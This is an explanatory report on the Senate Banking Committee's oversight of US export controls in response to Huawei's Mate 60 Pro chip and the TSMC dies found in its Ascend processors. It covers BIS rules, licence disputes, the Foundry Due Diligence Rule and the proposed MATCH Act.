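# The Senate Banking Committee's response to Huawei's advanced chips, 2023–2026

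## The export rules on Huawei and the committee's powers over them

The US Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (the Senate Banking Committee) oversees the law under which the United States restricts exports of sensitive technology. Since 2023 it has had to respond to two developments involving Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and AI processors. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced chip made in China. In October 2024 silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, was found in Huawei's AI processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls and issues export licenses, had been writing rules since 2019 to prevent both outcomes.

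BIS writes the export rules, revokes licences and fines companies. The committee cannot do any of these things itself, but it can make BIS explain its actions and, with the rest of Congress, change the law BIS works under.

### From design to finished chip

Producing an advanced chip usually involves several companies. One company designs the circuits with specialised software, most of it from American firms. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs its chips. The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC is a foundry, as is Shanghai-based SMIC, the largest in China.

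The foundry works on thin discs of silicon. It lays down a film of material, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto the coating through a kind of stencil, and etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this dozens of times, until the disc holds many copies of the same circuit. Each copy, once cut out, is a die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The last step is packaging, which means mounting the die on a base with electrical contacts, often beside memory or other dies, then sealing and testing the result. A different company in a different country may do the packaging, so a foundry can ship dies without seeing the product they end up in.

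The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists materials, manufacturing steps, machines, design software and packaging techniques as separate inputs to a chip. A government that controls one of these inputs has some power over the finished chip, wherever it is made.

A "7-nanometre process" is a generation of chip manufacturing. The number once referred to a physical dimension of the transistor, but nothing in a 7-nanometre chip now has to measure 7 nanometres. A lower number means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same area and more computing for the same power. The generations that matter for the Huawei rules are, from oldest to newest, 14, 10 and 7 nanometres.

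### How the rules closed in on Huawei and SMIC

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted Huawei as a buyer on 16 May 2019, when it added the company and 68 of its non-US affiliates, including HiSilicon, to the Entity List. Foreign organisations on the list may receive controlled US goods and technology only under licence. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gave as the main reason a federal indictment accusing Huawei of, among other things, supplying Iran from the United States without permission. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on the list. They need a majority vote to add a name and a unanimous vote to remove one.

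After a listing, a supplier needs an export licence, meaning BIS's permission for a particular sale that the rules would otherwise forbid. For Huawei, BIS adopted a "presumption of denial": it would refuse unless it had reason to do otherwise. That is a good deal softer than a ban. Going by licensing data from the period after the listings, the Congressional Research Service (2022) put the approvals for Huawei at 113 licences worth $61.4 billion, with another 48 applications, worth $29.8 billion, returned without action. (An approved licence sets a ceiling on what a supplier may sell. Actual sales can be much lower.)

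The 2019 listing also had a gap. BIS's rules covered American goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods that contained more than a set share of controlled American content. A chip that TSMC made in Taiwan to HiSilicon's design could fall outside both categories, even though TSMC made it on American machines.

BIS tried to close that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The rule already existed in a narrower form, and in May 2020 BIS wrote a version aimed at Huawei. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) gives an example that matches TSMC's situation without naming the company. A foundry outside the United States makes a chip to a design developed by Huawei or a listed affiliate. Equipment essential to making the chip, including testing equipment, is itself the product of certain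 US technology or software. If there is knowledge that the chip is headed for Huawei, it falls under US rules and nobody may deliver it without a licence. Chips already in production on 15 May 2020 could still be delivered until mid-September.

This left Huawei free to buy chips designed by other companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS widened the rule in August 2020 to cover chips from any source if they were made using US-controlled equipment or software.

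The May 2020 rule covers transfers within a country as well as exports, so a Chinese foundry that uses American tools to make a chip for Huawei in China can need a licence, just as TSMC would. The rule also depends on what the foundry knows. It clearly applies when the foundry knows its dies are going to Huawei, but whether it applies is less clear when a customer has hidden Huawei's involvement.

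BIS added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020, on much less strict terms than Huawei. It would presume denial only for items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes" (10 nanometres and below), as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, and would judge everything else case by case. A senior Commerce official told reporters that SMIC was still making older chips and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach 10 nanometres, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The official called the listing "a forward-looking technology redline".

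The restriction left gaps because many chipmaking machines can be used for several generations of chips. A machine that SMIC could use at 14 nanometres as well as at 7 was arguably not "uniquely required" for 7. BIS approved 188 licences for SMIC, worth $41.9 billion, according to the same data as the Huawei figures. The August 2020 version of the foreign direct product rule applied to no Chinese company except Huawei.

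In October 2022 BIS shifted to controls on China as a whole. The new rule restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them, including goods from foreign manufacturers that relied on US technology. It also limited what Americans could do to support advanced chip production in China. According to *Export Controls*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, BIS revised the controls with two further rules in 2023 and updated the technical specifications in 2024.

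By the time the Mate 60 Pro appeared, there were two overlapping sets of export controls, one aimed at named companies and one at China as a whole. The think tank CSIS described the older, company-based controls as an explicit attempt to stop Huawei and SMIC from designing and making chips more advanced than 10 nanometres, which would include the phone's 7-nanometre chip.

### Why a banking committee

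Rule XXV of the Senate's standing rules gives the Banking Committee jurisdiction over export controls, along with price controls and defence production. This grouping suggests that Banking has export controls because Congress once treated them as part of managing the wartime and post-war economy, when keeping scarce goods at home mattered as much as keeping them from an enemy. In the House of Representatives, the Foreign Affairs Committee has jurisdiction over export controls.

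The current statute, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, is the source of BIS's main export control powers and follows the same division. The president must notify Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs in advance of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain the reasons for it, but the requirement gives neither committee a veto.

ECRA also exempts most of BIS's export control work from the general federal law on public comment and judicial review. In most cases, a company or campaign group that objects to a BIS rule therefore has little chance of challenging it successfully in court. This makes the committees more important, because Congress is one of the few outside checks on BIS.

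Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, chaired the committee until January 2025, and Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, was the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party). When Republicans took the Senate, Scott became chair and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, became ranking member.

### What the committee can compel

Hearings are the committee's most visible tool. The chair picks the subject and invites witnesses, who mostly come willingly. If they refuse, Senate rules allow the committee to subpoena people and documents. This threat is weaker against BIS, because the law that lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court largely exempts executive branch officials acting in their official capacity. A hearing can't change a rule, but it can put nonbinding proposals on the record. At the committee's hearing on China and emerging technology on 18 January 2024, Kilcrease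 (2024), in *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity*, urged Congress to raise BIS's budget and to require an evaluation of "novel export controls, such as the foreign direct product rules".

The committee has more leverage over nominees. The Senate must confirm the under secretary who runs BIS, and the nomination goes through Banking first. The Senate confirmed Jeffrey Kessler, the current under secretary, in March 2025, according to the political-data service Legis1. Senators can hold up a nominee until they get answers or promises. After the Senate confirms the nominee, though, the committee cannot withdraw its approval, and the official decides whether to keep those promises.

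Senators can send written questions, called questions for the record, to hearing witnesses and nominees, whose answers are published. These questions suit details too complex for five minutes of live questioning, and the answers give senators a written record to hold officials to. Nominees have a strong reason to reply, more so than sitting officials, but either can respond without answering the question.

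The committee's strongest power to obtain information is in ECRA, at 50 U.S.C. 4820(h)(2)(B)(i). BIS must keep export licence applications, licences and investigation files from the public unless the Commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. But under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, any information that the government obtains under the export control rules "shall be made available" to a committee with jurisdiction when its chair or its ranking member asks. The ranking member, who is the senior senator of the minority, can therefore make the request alone, without a vote or the chair's permission, as Warren did in July 2026.

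The provision covers only information the government has already obtained, so the committee cannot use it to make BIS open an investigation or write an analysis. It sets no deadline and no penalty for delay. Members who receive confidential material may not disclose it unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A ranking member who learns which licences BIS granted to Huawei's suppliers therefore needs the support of enough majority members to disclose them outside the committee.

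Legislation is the committee's only tool that can force BIS to change a rule, but it is also the hardest to use, because the House and the president must accept any bill the committee sends to the full Senate. Brown gave an example in January 2024. The Senate had added two of the committee's priorities to the annual defence bill, one on Chinese purchases of American farmland and one on US investment in Chinese technology, with 91 of 100 senators voting for each. The House blocked both. Smaller reforms to BIS come up regularly. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a proposal that would, among other things, set up technical advisory committees for the agency's licensing work.

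### Committee, member or another committee

The Senate Banking Committee acts when it holds a hearing, issues a subpoena, or votes on a nominee or a bill. A letter from some of its members is not an act of the committee, even when the ranking member signs it under that title. News reports often credit the committee with actions it did not take.

In spring 2025, Warren and five other Democrats on the committee wrote to the White House budget office to demand its legal justification for withholding $20 million that Congress had set aside for BIS, about a tenth of the agency's budget. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reasonably described this as an inquiry by the committee's Democrats, but the committee itself had made no decision, and the budget office had no legal duty to reply. Unlike that letter, a request under section 4820 has the force of law, even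 though it comes from one senator.

Other committees also work on export controls. House Foreign Affairs released BIS licensing data in October 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The appropriations committees, not House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking, set BIS's budget.

### Brown's complaint and BIS's budget

At the January 2024 hearing, Brown (2024), in *Statement of Chairman Sherrod Brown*, said the committee had updated the export control law five years earlier and now had to judge whether the government's legal powers and funding were equal to the threat from China. Brown praised the Biden administration for adding hundreds of China-based entities to restricted trade lists, introducing country-wide chip controls and stepping up enforcement, but criticized BIS's funding. Citing Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, Brown said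 the bureau's export control budget was "roughly the same as it was a decade ago" despite a growing workload, and that this "isn't good enough".

Brown also wanted better analysis of how the controls affected China and American companies, and more pressure on allies to adopt similar controls. The statement came less than five months after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, but it doesn't mention Huawei or SMIC.

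Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026 in *Public Law 119–74* (2026), 23% more than the year before but well short of the 59% increase the agency sought. The fiscal 2025 budget was about $191 million, based on figures in Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025).

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, nearly double its previous funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that BIS's enforcement unit was "overburdened" and that the money would pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2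 million.

That bill is not law. The fiscal year began on 1 October without it, and the government is running on a stopgap that continues current funding through 11 December 2026, with some exceptions. Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) mentions no exception for BIS in its account of the draft, so the agency is probably still spending at about the $235 million rate. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expects another stopgap lasting into February or March, which could keep BIS at that rate for longer.

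## Judging the Mate 60 Pro chip and tightening controls on SMIC and Huawei

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023 without saying who had made its processor. Within days TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses electronics, took one apart for Bloomberg News and found a Kirin 9000s, a HiSilicon design that SMIC had manufactured on a 7-nanometre process.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and also sat on Banking, told Semafor that the industry had believed China could not yet make 7-nanometre chips. Jim Lewis of CSIS told Semafor that the phone "shouldn't have been a surprise", because countries under tight export controls keep working on substitutes, as they had with satellites and machine tools. TechInsights' discovery of a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022 supports Lewis's point. But a phone processor is much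 more complicated, and Huawei needed millions of them.

BIS had designed its rules to keep SMIC from making chips at 10 nanometres or below. Either SMIC had found a legal way around them, which would call for tighter rules, or somebody had broken them, which would call for penalties.

### Whether SMIC broke the law

On 14 September 2023, ten House Republicans, led by Michael McCaul, then chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS. They argued that US technology is so common in chip production that the reports about the phone suggested a violation (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They inferred this from how the industry works and had no evidence about a particular machine or shipment.

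Two kinds of transaction could have broken the rules: the sale of chipmaking tools to SMIC, and SMIC's delivery of finished chips to Huawei.

Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Elise Stefanik wrote in April 2024 that SMIC had allegedly used equipment from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. Their letter (Office of Senator Marco Rubio, 2024) relied on a Bloomberg report. But SMIC could legally own American machines. Estevez told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 March 2024 that SMIC had obtained tools before BIS updated its controls in October 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*. The "uniquely required" wording in SMIC's Entity List terms had also made licences possible for machines that could make older chips as well.

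SMIC could still have been in breach if it used licensed equipment in ways the licence did not allow. McCaul (2024) argued in a letter to Estevez that November that SMIC was probably doing this. Only SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line, faced a presumption of denial, while the rest of SMIC faced few restrictions. A bridge for moving wafers connected SMIC South to an unrestricted plant. BIS could therefore block a supplier from shipping a part to SMIC South but approve the same part for the plant next door. McCaul called SMIC South's progress a "smoking gun" because, he reasoned, it could not have made the chips if everyone had kept to their licences.

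SMIC's 7-nanometre chips do not by themselves show that it broke the export rules. McCaul had warned in 2020 that the "uniquely required" wording might restrict almost nothing. If so, SMIC could have bought much of what it needed legally, and the chips would be evidence that the rule was badly written more than that SMIC violated it. Showing a violation would take an inspection or records of where machines and parts went. McCaul asked BIS to check every SMIC plant and to pause SMIC's licences if China refused a full audit.

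The case over the finished chips is simpler because it doesn't depend on when SMIC bought the machines or whether it bought them legally. Under the foreign direct product rule, SMIC would have needed a licence to deliver the chip if it knew the chip was for Huawei, and it almost certainly knew. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on China, told Semafor in September 2023 that SMIC may have violated this rule.

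BIS would still have to establish that SMIC made the chip, that the equipment it used falls under the rule and that the delivery was unlicensed. At the March 2024 hearing, Estevez said "We'll assume that it was SMIC", according to a Bloomberg report carried by the trade publication AJOT. On the equipment, Lewis found it difficult but not impossible to believe that China had made the chip entirely on its own. A breach of the Huawei rule therefore looks likely on the public evidence, but a breach involving the equipment is harder to show.

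### The officials' replies

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a House committee on 19 September 2023 that the government had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. Six months later McCaul asked Estevez whether SMIC had violated the export rules. Estevez replied, "Potentially, yes," but declined to say whether BIS was investigating. McCaul said he thought SMIC had violated them, though he noted that he was not a scientist.

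Estevez also played down the achievement, Export Compliance Daily reported. He said SMIC's process had a low yield, meaning many of the dies on each wafer did not work, and that no commercial company could sustain it. SMIC's existing tools would "ossify over time", he said, and the process would get worse.

These points are relevant to whether the controls were still working, but not to whether SMIC broke the law, since a single unlicensed delivery can be a violation. A low yield raises the cost of each working chip, but a foundry with state support can keep producing at a cost that would bankrupt a commercial rival.

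Huawei's phone sales cast doubt on Raimondo's assessment. Rubio and Stefanik, citing the Wall Street Journal, said Huawei's domestic smartphone sales rose 64% in 2023. Not every phone had the new chip, but that growth is hard to explain if SMIC could make only very small quantities.

Estimates for Huawei's Ascend AI processors vary much more. The processors use far larger dies than a phone chip, so a defect is more likely to ruin one. McCaul's November 2024 letter cited industry experts who thought SMIC might soon produce more than a million Ascend 910B and 910C processors. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, told a House subcommittee that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C alone in 2026.

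The last figure is a planned amount, and none of the three shows what SMIC can do on its own, because Huawei also had a stock of dies made by TSMC. Still, the figures are consistent with Estevez's view that SMIC's process was holding Huawei back. The prediction that SMIC's tools would decay is weaker because it depends on SMIC being unable to get spare parts and repairs from anyone, including suppliers outside the United States.

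### Demands to revoke licences

Members of Congress were pressing BIS about Huawei's licences before the Mate 60 Pro appeared. At a Banking Committee hearing on 31 May 2023, Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, questioned Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export licensing. Reuters had reported that BIS had prepared rules to revoke Huawei-related licences, even for less sensitive technology, and that the Biden administration had held back such measures to limit damage to relations with China after the spy balloon incident.

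At a committee hearing, Kendler told Senator Bill Hagerty that "we do not have a draft rule in place at this time". Asked whether anyone had told BIS to back off, Kendler said only that the issue was under "deep analysis", according to *Hagerty Asks Why Biden Administration is Delaying Expanded Export Controls on Huawei* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2023). The demand for expanded controls was Hagerty's own, not the committee's.

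After the Mate 60 Pro's release, the first and strongest demands came from the House and individual senators, not from the Banking Committee. Ten House Republicans wanted BIS to revoke all existing licences for SMIC and Huawei and deny new ones. They also called for sanctions blocking both companies' assets, a ban on some imports of SMIC chips, and criminal charges against executives. They asked for a briefing within two weeks.

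Their letter also complained that BIS had licensed sales "worth hundreds of billions of dollars" to companies under Communist Party control. The Congressional Research Service's figures for Huawei and SMIC total about $103 billion. The refusal rate supports the complaint better than this total does, since McCaul wrote that BIS had denied fewer than 1% of licence applications for SMIC over the six months covered by the data.

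Later figures were hard to get. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023), BIS was asked in March 2022 for monthly reports on every SMIC licence decision. It replied nearly nine months later with a two-page letter that contained none of the data.

In April 2024, after Huawei announced a laptop with Intel's new Core Ultra 9 processor, Stefanik and Rubio, who was not on the Banking Committee, urged Raimondo to revoke all of Huawei's export licences immediately. They wrote that some licences from 2020 were still active and had let Intel and Qualcomm sustain Huawei's computer and phone businesses. They argued that BIS would not deserve the extra money it sought if it could not keep American technology from adversaries. A Commerce spokesperson said the department would "respond through the appropriate channels", according to Export Compliance Daily's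 *Lawmakers Call for Revoking Huawei’s Export Licenses*.

On 7 May, less than two weeks after the letter, the Commerce Department revoked some of the licences, including ones held by Intel and Qualcomm. The timing suggests that the pressure helped, though BIS had been reviewing Huawei's licences for more than a year. The revocations only partly answered the letter, because these licences let American companies sell finished chips to Huawei and did not cover the machines at SMIC.

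### The Banking Committee's hearings and nominees

The committee held two hearings in 2024 that covered export controls on China. At the first, in January, Kilcrease testified that controls imposed by the United States alone lose their effect over time because foreign companies replace American suppliers. Kilcrease gave the example of satellites, where Europe did not match the American controls, European firms helped China's industry develop, and American firms lost the sales anyway.

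Kendler testified again at the second hearing, on 25 July 2024, four months after Estevez's "potentially, yes". Brown, Scott and Kendler did not mention Huawei or SMIC in their opening statements, according to the record in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026). Brown spoke mostly about offshoring and American manufacturing. Kendler described the 2022 and 2023 chip controls as a way to slow China's military use of AI, and asked for more funding.

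Scott was more concerned about the cost of the controls. He cited a New York Federal Reserve study and said that the Biden administration's chip controls had caused job losses and $130 billion in financial losses across the industry. But he also wanted the United States to work with allies so that China could not get around American controls "by simply buying these same technologies and equipment from our friends".

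The question of a breach came up more directly in 2025, when the committee considered President Trump's nominees for BIS. In a letter on 26 February, the day before Kessler's hearing, Warren asked whether Huawei and SMIC had violated US law by producing 7-nanometre chips with US technology and, if so, whether Kessler would commit to revoking their remaining licences (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She argued that leaving reported violations unaddressed damaged American credibility and would embolden adversaries.

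In the written answers released by the Senate Banking Committee, Kessler declined to prejudge whether any company had broken the law, but promised to "review this case and consider the appropriate response, including with respect to existing licenses". That is a reasonable position for someone who might have to decide the case, but the promise is hard to enforce because it included no deadline or commitment to report the result.

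Warren also asked for "timely and comprehensive" replies to requests for licensing information under ECRA. Kessler agreed only to comply with the law, which sets no deadline for replies.

Warren asked Landon Heid, the nominee to run export licensing, what steps he would take to strengthen controls on chipmaking equipment, given Huawei's 7-nanometre chips. Heid named no steps, but replied that the United States could not let Huawei use US technology to make gains that harm national security (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). He was not asked the question about a breach. On requests for licensing information, he gave a plain "Yes", which Kessler had avoided.

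In June 2025, Warren asked David Peters, the nominee for assistant secretary for export enforcement, whether there had been a breach. Peters answered only "Yes," without explanation or evidence (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), and Warren's list had no follow-up about licences. The answer carries some weight because Peters was in line to run the office that investigates violations, but it was a nominee's opinion, and BIS had not made a finding.

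The answer did not win Warren's support. The committee approved Peters on 23 July by 13 votes to 11, along party lines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement*. Warren called Peters "woefully unprepared", citing Peters's failure to say whether AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates needed strong safeguards to keep chips from reaching China.

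### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed a law to govern SMIC's access to equipment. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, both members of the Banking Committee, led the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The Senate referred the bill to the committee on 13 April.

The bill would give the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the chipmaking equipment and the plants it covers. Within 150 days, Commerce would have to require licences to send the listed American equipment anywhere in China, with a policy of refusing them. Plants that foreign companies already own and run there would be exempt. Commerce would also have to restrict sales of a much wider range of goods to the covered plants.

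According to a summary from Senator Andy Kim's office, the covered plants would include every facility run by Huawei, SMIC and three other Chinese chipmakers. This would end the distinction between SMIC South and the building next door, as well as the argument over which machines are "uniquely required" for advanced chips.

The equipment includes immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to project circuit patterns onto silicon through a thin layer of water. China has not been able to buy the newer extreme ultraviolet machines, so its foundries depend on the older type for their most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the leading supplier.

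The bill would give Japan and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and the departments could extend that once, by up to 90 days. If either country refused, Commerce would have to apply US controls to equipment exported from it. Those controls could cover a foreign machine with any American content, whereas existing rules generally apply only if that content exceeds a set share.

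Foreign suppliers would also need a US licence to service equipment in the covered plants, and the policy would again be to refuse it. This requirement matters most for Estevez's prediction because lithography machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts. If ASML's engineers can keep SMIC's tools running, the tools will not decay as he expected.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* also stresses that no future administration could undo the act's controls without Congress, whereas BIS can loosen its own rules whenever a president wants a trade deal with China. Needing Congress to act would also make mistakes harder to correct.

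The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Dutch MPs then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

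China objected in July when members of Congress moved to add the MATCH Act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Before these objections, the sponsors had presented the bill in the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) as a way to stop China from buying "chokepoint" equipment that it cannot build itself and to level the playing field. American companies already face restrictions that their Dutch and Japanese competitors do not. The bill also describes a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, as the best and most sustainable route.

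Kilcrease's testimony partly supports both sides. The satellite example shows why controls need allies, but Kilcrease also thought the right approach could win their broad support. A 150-day ultimatum may get the Netherlands to comply without persuading it, and the United States would still need Dutch officials to help enforce the rules.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is through the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This was the chair's decision, not a committee vote.

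Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the three bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Two of the bills concern chips more than the machines that make them. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export. Warren supports all three bills.

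Faisal reports that negotiators have softened the MATCH Act's servicing rule, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. How much this helps SMIC depends on whether the final text keeps the policy of refusing requests for permission. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released that text, and neither chamber had voted on the final defence bill.

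## Closing the route by which Huawei obtained chips from TSMC

Controls on SMIC's machines matter less if Huawei can get dies from a better foundry abroad. TechInsights, the firm that took apart the Mate 60 Pro, later bought a Huawei card for training AI models and published its analysis of the card's processor, an Ascend 910B, on 9 October 2024. The die came from TSMC, although press reports had described the processor as a 7-nanometre SMIC product.

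A Taiwanese official told Reuters that TechInsights had informed TSMC before publishing, according to Asia Times. TSMC then opened an investigation, stopped shipments to a client in mainland China and notified the Taiwanese and US governments. Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reports that TSMC went to the Commerce Department after receiving a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Ascend. Both accounts could be true if the client was still placing orders when TechInsights contacted TSMC.

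The client was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, and Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since that year. The teardown is consistent with TSMC's statement if TSMC believed the dies were for Sophgo, but with Huawei's only if Huawei meant that it did not place the orders itself. Asia Times pointed out that TSMC had worked on the original Ascend 910 before the 2019 restrictions, and would have to explain why such a similar design did not make it suspicious.

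Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained range from hundreds of thousands to millions. A figure in the hundreds of thousands would fit the expected 2024 supply of Ascend 910B processors, which Asia Times put at 500,000, but that supply figure covers only one year. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote of "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024 (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Warren, citing press reports, wrote more cautiously of "potentially millions". Neither Moolenaar nor Warren shows a calculation. CSIS gave a more specific basis in 2025, reporting that anonymous government sources put the total above two million. Estimates of dies and estimates of processors cannot be compared directly, because Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two dies.

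Moolenaar reacted first, on 23 October 2024, calling the discovery a "catastrophic failure" of export control policy and demanding answers from BIS and TSMC about its scale. A week later Mark Warner wrote to President Biden on his own behalf, not the Banking Committee's. He criticized the Commerce Department's "apparent lax monitoring" of TSMC and "repeated leadership failures" in enforcement, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. He asked Biden to assess and strengthen the controls. The department replied that no Commerce Department had ever been tougher on China and said it had restricted more than 400 Chinese companies.

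### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

Since October 2023, BIS had given foundries warning signs to look for. One was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked fast memory that AI processors use. A foundry that saw this sign had to investigate before shipping the product.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die just below that number and have another company package it into a product above the limits. Contracts could also bar a foundry from examining the customer's design file, and even with the file, the foundry could find it hard to tell how powerful the chip would be.

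The document set out the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which foundries had to follow from 31 January 2025. The rule covers logic dies, which do the computing, rather than memory dies. When a foundry or packaging company wants to ship a logic die made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or one with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those processes, the rule presumes that the die is a controlled AI chip for data centres. There are three ways to overcome this presumption.

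The first depends on who designed the die. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, which officials from several agencies had vetted. It included Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. An unlisted company could count as an authorised designer if it was headquartered in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, had no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agreed to give the foundry information for BIS. From 13 April 2026 it also had to apply for approved status, and its authorisation lapsed 180 days after it applied.

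In the other two ways, either the foundry packages the die outside China and the other embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies packages it. The packager must attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The packager estimates the number of transistors in each die by multiplying its area by the number the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the estimates for all the dies in the package. At 90 million per square millimetre, for example, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as 18 billion transistors. A package with one such die is under the limit, but a package with two has 36 billion and is over it. A customer therefore can't get under the limit just by splitting a large processor into smaller dies in the same package.

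Foundries must also send BIS a quarterly report on their authorised designers that lists the products and quantities sold. Each report includes a vetting form with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight forwarder or whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If the foundry answers "yes" and cannot resolve the concern, it must investigate further before shipping.

### The dispute over whether the rule still worked

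The presumption determines a die's category, while other provisions set out which destinations require a licence for that category. Exports to China in that category had required one since 2022. For much of the rest of the world, the requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the same week as the foundry rule. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it.

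Warren later argued, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), that this "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the licence requirement that made it effective. A foundry might still have to treat a die as an AI chip, but could ship it without a licence to an unvetted company, such as one in Malaysia. Warren wrote that this recreated the circumstances that had let Huawei obtain TSMC's dies.

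That comparison is slightly overstated, because the client that TSMC cut off in 2024 was in mainland China, and sending dies presumed to be AI chips there still required a licence. The gap Warren described would have helped a company that posed as non-Chinese.

BIS first addressed the confusion on 31 May 2026, in guidance about buyers with Chinese parent companies. Sales of advanced AI chips to these buyers had required a licence since 17 November 2023, wherever the buyer was (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so companies asked whether the requirement had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. BIS said it had remained in force throughout (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has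 Limits*).

Officials were less united than the guidance suggests. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a June Bloomberg report that some worried a loophole had let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while others disputed that any gap had existed. That dispute was about finished chips, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that the guidance did not deal with front companies ordering custom chips from a foundry.

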